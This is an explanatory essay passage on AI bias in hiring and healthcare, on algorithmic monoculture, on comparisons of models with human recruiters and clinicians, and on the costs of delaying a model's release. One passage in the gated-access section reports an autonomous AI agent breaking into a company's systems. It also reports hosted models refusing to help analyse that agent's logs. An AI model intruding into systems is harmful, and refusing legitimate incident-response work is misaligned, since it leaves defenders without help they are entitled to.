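None of these experiments followed people for weeks afterwards. Glickman and Sharot write that how long the effect lasts still needs research, and the Cornell experiments measured only short-term changes. The longest-lasting effect in this evidence continued after people stopped using the AI, but only within the same experiment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical diagnosis went on making its kind of error when they had to classify images alone.

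Some research suggests that deep prejudices change less than weaker attitudes, which respond more to new information. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which is about predictive text and gender bias, notes that showing people examples that contradict a stereotype can briefly reduce their implicit bias, but that such biases are hard to change for good. If they are also hard to strengthen, a few stereotyped stories will not make most adults lastingly more prejudiced. Glickman and Sharot suggest that children may be more susceptible, but they did not test any.

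A temporary effect can still do lasting harm. If a recruiter picks up a slight bias from her software each morning and loses it each evening, the applicants it led her to reject that day are still rejected. Repeated use could also strengthen the effect, since participants in the faces experiment became steadily more biased over 300 trials. But a recruiter also meets applicants, talks to colleagues and sees how new employees perform, any of which might correct her bias.

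Bias can also spread to people who never use the model. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites research in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms. Their readers would see these descriptions under an Indian author's name, with no sign that a model had helped write them.

### Warnings, training and human review

In the Cornell experiments, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce its effect on their views, whether the warning came before they wrote or immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the earlier warning to help, because similar warnings had reduced the effect of misinformation. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a weaker warning, because it does not mention a particular bias.

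Training has shown some promise, but less than the publicity suggests. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before judging the résumés. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures about status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that "bias dropped 13%" among people who took the test first. The paper describes the 13% as a trend. Taking the test first did change how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs overall, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant. Participants' scores also did not predict their decisions, so it is unclear what the test would have taught them.

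Lawmakers rely on human review more than any other safeguard, including in the European and Colorado rules on consequential decisions. It is also common in hiring, and Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it. But the reviewers in their experiment corrected very little of the AI's bias. Severe bias raised white applicants' share of the AI's recommendations from 50%, meaning each group was chosen equally often, to 100%. It raised their share of the reviewers' choices from 50% to 90%, so the reviewers removed about a fifth of the bias. When the bias was moderate, they made no detectable correction.

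Previous experience of hiring made no measurable difference, although few participants would have been professional recruiters. Distrust of the AI helped only sometimes. When the AI severely favoured white applicants for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, people who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average. When the AI reversed that pattern, people who said the same changed theirs by 49 points. The first group may have recognised a familiar stereotype and discounted it. Wilson and colleagues cite a smaller study of German and Turkish applicants in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed its bias. Newer preferences found in hiring models, such as a slight one for women, are therefore harder for reviewers to discount, because they may not be looking for them.

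A company could ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. Naaman does something similar when he writes, using AI only after he has put down his own thoughts. Answering first stops a reviewer from copying the AI's recommendation, but participants in the faces experiment also answered first and still absorbed the model's bias over time. A company would need to check whether its reviewers' first opinions were moving towards the AI's.

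The most dependable remedy in these experiments was a less biased AI. Participants who received recommendations with no racial preference chose white and other applicants about equally often, and people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. Reviewers are still useful, because someone has to answer for the decision and notice circumstances the software missed. Aylin Caliskan, one of the paper's authors, said she did not want to "place all the responsibility on people using AI", and called on developers and policymakers to act as well.

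### Many employers, one model

When many organisations let the same model make decisions, its biased output can harm many people without changing anyone's mind. Researchers call this reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, and it means that the model's errors fall on the same people at every organisation that uses it.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is

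(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

or about one in a thousand. If all ten use one identical model with the same criteria, the first rejection guarantees the other nine, and the chance is one in two.

Monoculture also magnifies a bias between groups. Suppose each of ten employers rejects 50% of men and 55% of equally qualified women. If the employers decide independently, about 0.1% of the men and 0.25% of the women are rejected by all ten. If they share one model, those figures rise to 50% and 55%, and the gap between men and women grows from about 0.15 percentage points to 5.

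Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Human managers look for similar qualifications and share some prejudices, so their decisions are not independent. Companies also use different models and instructions. But switching to a different model may provide less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

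Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms shared a single model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got no interview. Some of these people were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% does not measure unfairness.

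More recent work on forecasting also finds correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured agreement between copies of one model. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

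N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, that is 10/7.12, or 1.4. A company that asked ten copies of a model to review an applicant would get little more than one opinion.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can fall almost to zero when an analyst chooses a different definition of independence or a different set of models and questions. If some questions are simply hard, even unrelated models will tend to miss the same ones. The cause of an error matters for the remedy, because using several models helps an applicant when the error is specific to one model, but not when the résumé misleads them all.

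Monoculture can also make hiring worse for employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. Each firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or a more accurate one from an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next person on the same list, without an independent evaluation that might show the algorithm misjudged that person.

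They prove that this loss can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would gain by adopting, whatever the other firm did. Yet if both firms adopt it, they hire worse employees in total than if both had relied on people. This doesn't happen if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

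The total loss from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large it can be in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare can stay high even if the same people lose every time.

Some applicants even benefit when firms share a model. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm had one job to fill, so the firms made about as many hires whichever models they used. When they all used the same model, successful applicants received more offers and ended up at firms they liked better. People the model ranked low did not benefit, and applying to more firms helped them less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they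 shared a model.

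## Whether models are more biased than the people whose judgment they replace

Withholding a biased model reduces discrimination only if the people who decide in its place discriminate less. The best evidence on human bias comes from American hiring, where employers on average still favour white applicants over otherwise identical Black applicants. Recent models mostly show smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction, but few researchers have tested people and a model on the same cases.

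### How employers treat identical applicants

Economists test employers with the same matched-pair method used on models, sending résumés from invented applicants and counting how many the employers contact. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with names like Emily Walsh and 6.45% of those with names like Lakisha Washington. The impact ratio is 6.45/9.65, or 0.67, well below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8.

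A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better résumés raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for applicants with white-sounding names but by only 0.5 points for those with Black-sounding names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The racial gap in callbacks was about the same at companies that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers as at other companies.

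A much larger experiment found a smaller gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. The companies contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or roughly 25% for white names and 23% for Black names, an impact ratio of about 0.92. The gap may be smaller than in 2004 because very large companies discriminate less than the smaller ones in the earlier experiment, rather than because employers in general have become fairer.

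Companies also differ widely around the average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most biased fifth of companies caused nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Suppose five companies receive equal numbers of applications and have gaps of 5, 2.2, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.6 points. The average gap is 2.1 points, but the first company causes 48% of the lost contacts. Using a model with a gap of 1.5 points in the same direction at all five would greatly reduce discrimination at the first company and increase it at the last two.

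The average is even less informative for sex. The companies contacted men and women equally often overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. A company therefore has to measure its own recruiters' bias to know whether a model would treat applicants more fairly than they do.

### What a fair comparison needs

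Gao and colleagues based their hiring test on the 2022 experiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap was almost the same as the employers', and all but one of the later models had smaller gaps. These results are hard to compare directly, because the models and the employers judged different applications and the same gap matters more when few applicants succeed. A gap of two percentage points gives one group twice the other's chance of an interview when the rates are 4% and 2%, but it hardly matters when they are 92% and 90%.

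In a fair comparison, people and the model judge the same cases with the same information. The comparison also needs a way to distinguish bias from correct judgement, which can be a matched pair or a known outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

The comparison also has to measure competence. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that some looked unbiased only because they matched keywords and could not really assess a résumé.

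Outcomes are often unknown for the people a decision-maker turned down. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in their study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial partly by predicting what those defendants would do if released. Court records show which released defendants committed crimes, but not what the jailed ones would have done.

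Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers compare an algorithm's choices with those of judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm can pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is known. If the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

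In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities. These results are weak evidence about chatbots, because they are old and concern a program built to make one prediction from court data. They do show that experienced people's decisions can leave a lot of room for improvement. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail study and the 2004 résumé experiment, says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day.

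### Recruiters and software on the same interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison in hiring. In 2024 the researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, and 1,019 applicants recorded answers to the same kind of interview questions. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored every interview on the same criteria. The table gives differences in average score as fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. "Minority applicants" here are mainly Black and Hispanic, and the comparison group mainly white and Asian.

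| Result | Recruiters | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Difference by sex | Men 0.11 higher | Women 0.25 higher |
| Difference by race | Minority applicants 0.14 lower | Minority applicants 0.19 higher |
| Men among the top 10% (59% of all applicants) | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| Minority applicants among the top 10% (32% of all applicants) | 30.0% | 42.0% |

If fairness means equal average scores, the AI tool was more biased than the recruiters, in the opposite direction. But the applicants were not matched pairs, and the women may have given better answers. The recruiters saw or heard the applicants, while the tool read only transcripts. An applicant's accent or face could have swayed the recruiters unfairly, but a recording might also have revealed something useful that the transcript left out.

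Avery and colleagues used the applicants' later careers to judge whether the AI's scores or the recruiters' were better. They found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When they used both scores together, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

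This suggests that the tool detected abilities the recruiters missed, but it does not show which of them was biased. The AI score predicted success about equally well within each sex and racial group, but a tool that added a quarter of a point to every woman's score could do the same, because the addition would not change how women ranked against each other. The AI score also explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role. Because more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform, some of the later employers may have relied on the same tool.

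The recruiters' scores had faults unrelated to prejudice. Their ratings of later answers closely followed their rating of the first, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the tool. The quality of their scoring also varied with the time of day. The tool's developers trained it on expert ratings of more than 125,000 interviews, so its scores partly reflect the pooled judgement of many people, which may be why they were steadier. Although the tool uses a language model to process the transcripts, it was trained specifically to score interviews, so a manager who pastes a transcript into a general chatbot cannot expect the same results.

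*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites extensive evidence that American clinicians undertreat pain in patients from racial minorities. It also describes an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. Young and Matthews gave 17 general-purpose models written cases in which only the patient's race and sex changed. In the larger of their two experiments, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

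The result is reassuring for pain ratings, because it rules out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. It is less reassuring for opioids, because the smaller experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between men and women in the emergency department. Also, no clinicians judged the same cases. The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. The white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

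### When a person still makes the decision

Many employers use AI for part of the hiring process and leave the decision to a recruiter. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied this arrangement with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent or to choose between the two. Recruiters then assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

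Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a person, and were 17% more likely to start the job and stay at least a month. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian's business school, about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI-led interviews to be lower quality. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired were no less productive, and suggest that the AI helped by conducting interviews more consistently while still adapting to each applicant.

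The evidence on bias is much weaker. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the other group. These figures measure what applicants perceived, and because the voice agent told them it was an AI, some may have assumed that it could not be sexist. People made all the hiring decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI would choose more fairly. After the experiment ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that had supplied the data, though the firm had no part in the analysis.

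*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Some applicants also did worse with the AI interviewer than the averages suggest. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of cases.

When a recruiter will use a model's advice, the useful comparison is between the recruiter alone and the recruiter with the model. The first experiment in *Better Together* (2025) kept the pool of candidates the same and varied only whether recruiters saw an AI-written interview report along with the résumé. Adding matched pairs of applicants to this design could show whether the report made recruiters more or less biased. In the experiments on biased recommendations described earlier, participants reproduced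 nearly all of the model's bias, which suggests that recruiters with the model would be about as biased as the model itself.

### Whether a less biased model should be released

According to the human-baseline argument, people should not reject a biased model in favour of a more biased person. Suppose 100,000 Black applicants apply to companies whose recruiters contact 25% of white applicants and 23% of equally qualified Black ones. The Black applicants lose 2,000 contacts to the recruiters' bias. If an equally competent model would reduce the gap to one percentage point, withholding it deprives these applicants of 1,000 contacts.

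The argument is convincing when the model would replace those recruiters and nothing better is available. But a less biased model may be on sale, and people can also improve. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that the way a company organises hiring affects how much it discriminates. If centralising the work would reduce the gap to half a point, the model with a one-point gap is no longer the fairer choice.

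A favourable comparison also supports only the use that researchers tested. A model that screens résumés more fairly than American recruiters may judge loan applications less fairly than Indian mortgage officers, and nobody has a comparable human baseline for the millions of stories a chatbot writes. The argument can therefore justify letting a model screen résumés, but not, by itself, releasing a general-purpose model for every use.

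Critics object that a model applies the same bias at every company that uses it. Recruiters' biases differ, so a woman who loses an interview at a company that favours men may gain one at a company that favours women. Companies that share a model lose this variety, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated bias in models to unequal rates of exclusion across the hiring system. The objection is weaker for race, because human bias already mostly favours white applicants. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 companies favoured white names at least slightly.

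Uniformity can also hide a bias. A hospital may notice that one doctor gives Black patients less pain relief than her colleagues do, but if all its doctors follow the same model, none of them stands out. Young and Matthews raise this worry about medical models. Models' answers can be strikingly uniform even when they agree with people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two models a scenario from an earlier study of people, in which a man and a woman both perform surgery and somebody says the man is more likely to be a doctor. Both models disapproved of the speaker, as people had, but most of Claude's ratings were the lowest possible.

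A model affects far more people than any single recruiter, but this matters less when the model takes over decisions that people were already making. A million applications require a million decisions whether one model or 5,000 recruiters read them, and the number of people harmed depends on the average bias. Scale increases the harm when cheap software leads to new decisions, for example if an employer starts ranking its entire staff every week because no manager has to do the work.

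A rejected applicant may also find a model harder to challenge than a person, because she cannot rely on the reasons it gives. But one case against a supplier can cover decisions at many employers, which is much easier than suing thousands of recruiters over the same pattern. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large companies, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

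Supporters of release can reply that a model's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. When employers contact about 24% of applicants, a simple test needs roughly 7,000 applications with each kind of name to have a good chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap. No recruiter could read that many without tiring or noticing the test, but a model can process them in an afternoon. Kline and colleagues needed their whole experiment to identify 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs*, a short commentary on the Philippine experiment, claims that "more tools are available for reducing AI bias than human bias".

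This advantage helps applicants only if somebody runs the right tests and acts on the results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. The groups fared equally overall, but there were disparities by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one group. An employer that plans to replace its recruiters with a model should therefore test how the model treats older women, as well as women and older people separately, and should run the same tests on the recruiters' decisions before replacing them.

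## What waiting costs and what it gains

Delaying a model's release avoids some biased output, but people go without the model's help in the meantime. Some of the best measurements of that help come from medicine.

### What trials in Sweden and Kenya measured

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

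Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates. The remaining cancers appeared between screenings, in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). These figures imply that screening caught about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Some of the extra 80 might never have made anyone ill, so the cancers that screening missed are a better test of benefit. The AI group had only about 11 fewer of those, which could be due to chance. Still, the software reduced the radiologists' workload without increasing missed cancers or false alarms.

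Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Its assistant, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. It checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer must read a red alert before continuing, but makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the assistant. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, or about 22,000 fewer a year across the clinics. Seven of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

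Fewer errors in the records did not clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured health outcomes directly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Officers with the assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans but did not prescribe antibiotics more accurately.

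The effect may have been weak partly because officers often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in only a fifth of those cases. The assistant cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit would probably be worth having. However, supporters of fast release should not present 16% fewer errors as 16% fewer sick people.

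The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about bias. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the assistant's effect differed by patients' age or sex, but the trial had only 196 treatment failures in total, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Whether gated access could have provided the same benefits

The Swedish benefit did not depend on public release, because hospitals use this kind of software on behalf of their patients. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara, a specialist product from ScreenPoint Medical. Holding back a chatbot because it writes stereotyped stories would not have delayed any scans.

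Penda could in principle have used GPT-4o through gated access. It is an identifiable organisation, and Kenya's health ministry and an ethics committee approved its study. It gave the model instructions that included summaries of clinical guidelines, and did not retrain it. But the developer would have had to choose Penda before it had any results, and might reasonably have preferred a famous hospital. Penda built its first assistant in February 2024, found that officers used it in only about 60% of visits, and then redesigned it through many rounds of testing.

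Access restrictions can also exclude the people who would benefit most. In October 2026, OpenAI was offering verified medical professionals in the United States a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). A clinical officer in Nairobi would not qualify. Yet sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so a second opinion from a model is more valuable there.

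Gated access suits scientific research better than medicine because a research team can use the model once and publish a result that helps everyone, while a clinic needs it for every patient. After Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration, for example, researchers could still obtain the model. The main loss from gating is the work of people the developer would not think to approve, such as an amateur mathematician or a biologist at a poor university. A developer could reduce that loss by publishing its criteria, answering applications within days and accepting a colleague's reference in place of a well-known employer.

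Gated access can also help a developer learn about a model before a wider release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, partly to learn about the model in this way.

Some users need a model that no provider can control. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a break-in that the AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent had entered its systems, and its staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions. Commercial hosted models refused because their safeguards treated the attacker's code as offensive material. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. A historian of racist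 propaganda could have the same trouble with a model that refuses offensive text. In both cases, though, a provider could give identified users a version with fewer refusals, as Commey suggests for emergencies.

Gated access works worst for ordinary help, such as explaining a tenancy agreement to someone who reads the language poorly, because no developer could approve millions of such people one by one. So even if a delay exempts scientists and hospitals, everyone else still loses some benefit, and the trials did not measure how much.

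### A six-month delay in numbers

A simple example shows which facts decide whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a model would provide a benefit of 10 a month and cause harm of 3 a month through its bias, in arbitrary units. Its developer could release it now or spend six months reducing the harm to 1 a month. Either way, something better will replace the model 36 months from now. The example assumes that a month's benefit counts the same whenever it comes and that one person's gain can offset another's loss. Many people would dispute the second assumption.

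If nobody can correct the model after release, as with most copies of open weights, the totals are:

Release now: 36 × (10 − 3) = 252

Wait six months: 30 × (10 − 1) = 270

Waiting produces a net gain of 18 units. It prevents 2 units of harm a month for 30 months, which gains 60, but gives up a net benefit of 7 units a month for six months, which loses 42.

That assumes the developer is certain to find a remedy. If it finds one with probability *p*, the expected gain is 60*p*, and waiting is better only when *p* exceeds 42/60, or 0.7. Past delays give little reason to expect such a high chance for bias in general, since neither OpenAI with GPT-2 nor Google with Imagen reported a measured reduction in bias by the end of its delay. The chance is better for a narrow, well-defined fault, such as the racial gaps in interview recommendations that researchers greatly reduced by neutralising a few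 internal signals.

The result changes if the model is hosted and the developer can find the remedy just as quickly after release. The model then causes harm of 3 a month for six months and 1 a month afterwards, and the net benefit totals 312. Waiting still yields 270. Waiting is better only if early release would also cause lasting damage worth more than 42 that the monthly figure leaves out, such as careers that never recover from a rejection. Total harm in the first six months would then exceed the benefit of 60.

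But a developer may have less reason to look for a remedy once customers are paying for the model. In this example, waiting is better if it raises the chance of a remedy within six months by more than 70 percentage points. A developer that would certainly fix the model before release should wait if it would have only a 20% chance of fixing it afterwards, but should release it if that chance is 50%. A promise to correct the model after release can therefore change the decision, especially if a regulator can enforce it.

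Other changes to the example move the threshold just as far. The table returns to a model that nobody can correct after release.

| Change to the example | Cost of waiting | Chance of a remedy needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | More than 70% |
| Approved users have the model during the delay, for a net benefit of 3.5 a month | 21 | More than 35% |
| People use an older model during the delay, with a benefit of 8 and harm of 3 a month | 12 | More than 20% |
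| The new model is replaced after 24 months | 42 | Waiting loses even with a certain remedy |

The third row is the strongest argument against counting all of a model's benefits as lost when its release is delayed. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's successor six months later, Penda would still have had its assistant, but without the improvement.

The last row supports the case against delay. In this example, waiting six months cannot do more good than harm unless people use the model for more than 27 months, and developers now replace their leading models much sooner than that. But a remedy that also works on later models would keep preventing harm, so delay is easier to justify for faults whose remedy the developer can reuse.

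### When harm cannot be undone

Economists have studied the same choice with more general models. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

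Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. Each year without one makes people more confident that it won't. In the model, a sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is how fast a disaster arrives if there is going to be one, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and L is the total loss to a sector that is stuck. Suppose μ is 20%, λ is 0.05 a year and η is 50%. The sector should then switch if the yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of the possible loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and a gain of 0.2% of the loss is enough. The sectors with the least to lose therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones wait.

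With figures like these, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) calculated in the working-paper version that full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. Adoption is slower in the second case because they assumed that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, and that a short delay matters little when the eventual benefits are enormous.

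Only some of this fits social bias. Irreversible harm is realistic when a model's weights are open, and for some of the people a model rejects. Companies could also realistically adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. An employer, for example, does not pay for a rejected applicant's lost wages. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use according to the damage companies ignore or, where that is impractical, barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A legislature could apply the second idea by letting chemists use a model before lenders can.

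Social bias differs from the kind of disaster the economic model assumes. Developers already know that their AI models have social bias, so five years without a disaster would not show that it was absent. The harm also builds up steadily through small decisions and usually leaves the technology worth using, whereas the economic model mainly considers damage so great that every sector would switch back if it could. The tests of larger and smaller AI models also showed that bias does not reliably grow with capability, which makes the argument that better models should spread more slowly much weaker.

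Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that many misuses become apparent before a technology is widespread.

### When people learn about harm through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation. Its model has two periods. In the first, a regulator chooses how widely people may use an AI system that might be harmful. If it is harmful, the chance that anyone notices equals the share of possible use that the regulator allowed, so a regulator who allows no use learns nothing about the harm.

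Suppose full use brings a benefit *b* of 10 in each period and, if the system is harmful, damage *d* of 40. The regulator puts the probability of harm at μ and values the second period at δ = 0.9 of the first. If it could learn nothing, it would allow the system only when μ was below 10/40, or 25%. But if it can withdraw the system after the first period, allowing full use is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

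This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39%. (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but it should be a plus, given the expression above.) A regulator that thinks the probability of harm is 35% should therefore accept an expected loss now, because it will learn whether to continue.

If the regulator cannot withdraw the system, the best choice is often partial use. With the same numbers, a regulator that puts the probability of harm at 24% would allow full use if it could learn nothing from use, but only about 53% of full use if it could learn. A regulator that puts the probability at 26% would allow no use if it could learn nothing, but about 47% if it could learn. The table gives the general results, where an optimist is a regulator that expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

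| How the regulator learns about harm | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Allow more use at first | Optimists allow less; pessimists may allow some |
| Through laboratory tests | No change | Optimists allow less; pessimists do not change |

Developers can find some social biases before release but learn about others only through use. Matched-pair tests don't require a release, and they would have caught much of the crude bias in early hiring models. But a developer cannot reproduce every employer's instructions or anticipate a company's agent that begins to favour one group after a few lucky hires. Gans's assumption is more realistic for faults like these.

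However, his model assumes that wider use makes people more likely to notice the harm, which is too optimistic. New York employers used hiring software for years without the public learning much about its bias. Regulators learn nothing from the release of an AI system to ten times as many people unless someone collects the results.

Detecting bias also takes less use than his model implies. Once a test on several thousand résumés has revealed a gap between groups, screening another million applicants adds little information and could do a lot of harm. That favours a limited trial over a general release or a pause. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

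### Limited testing, approval and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles build their model around such a trial. A developer can first release its system to a limited number of users. The chance of learning about the system's harms rises with the number of users, quickly at first and then more slowly. If a trial with 10,000 users were certain to reveal those harms, one with 2,500 might have a 50% chance and one with 100 a 10% chance. After the trial, the developer or the regulator decides whether to release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

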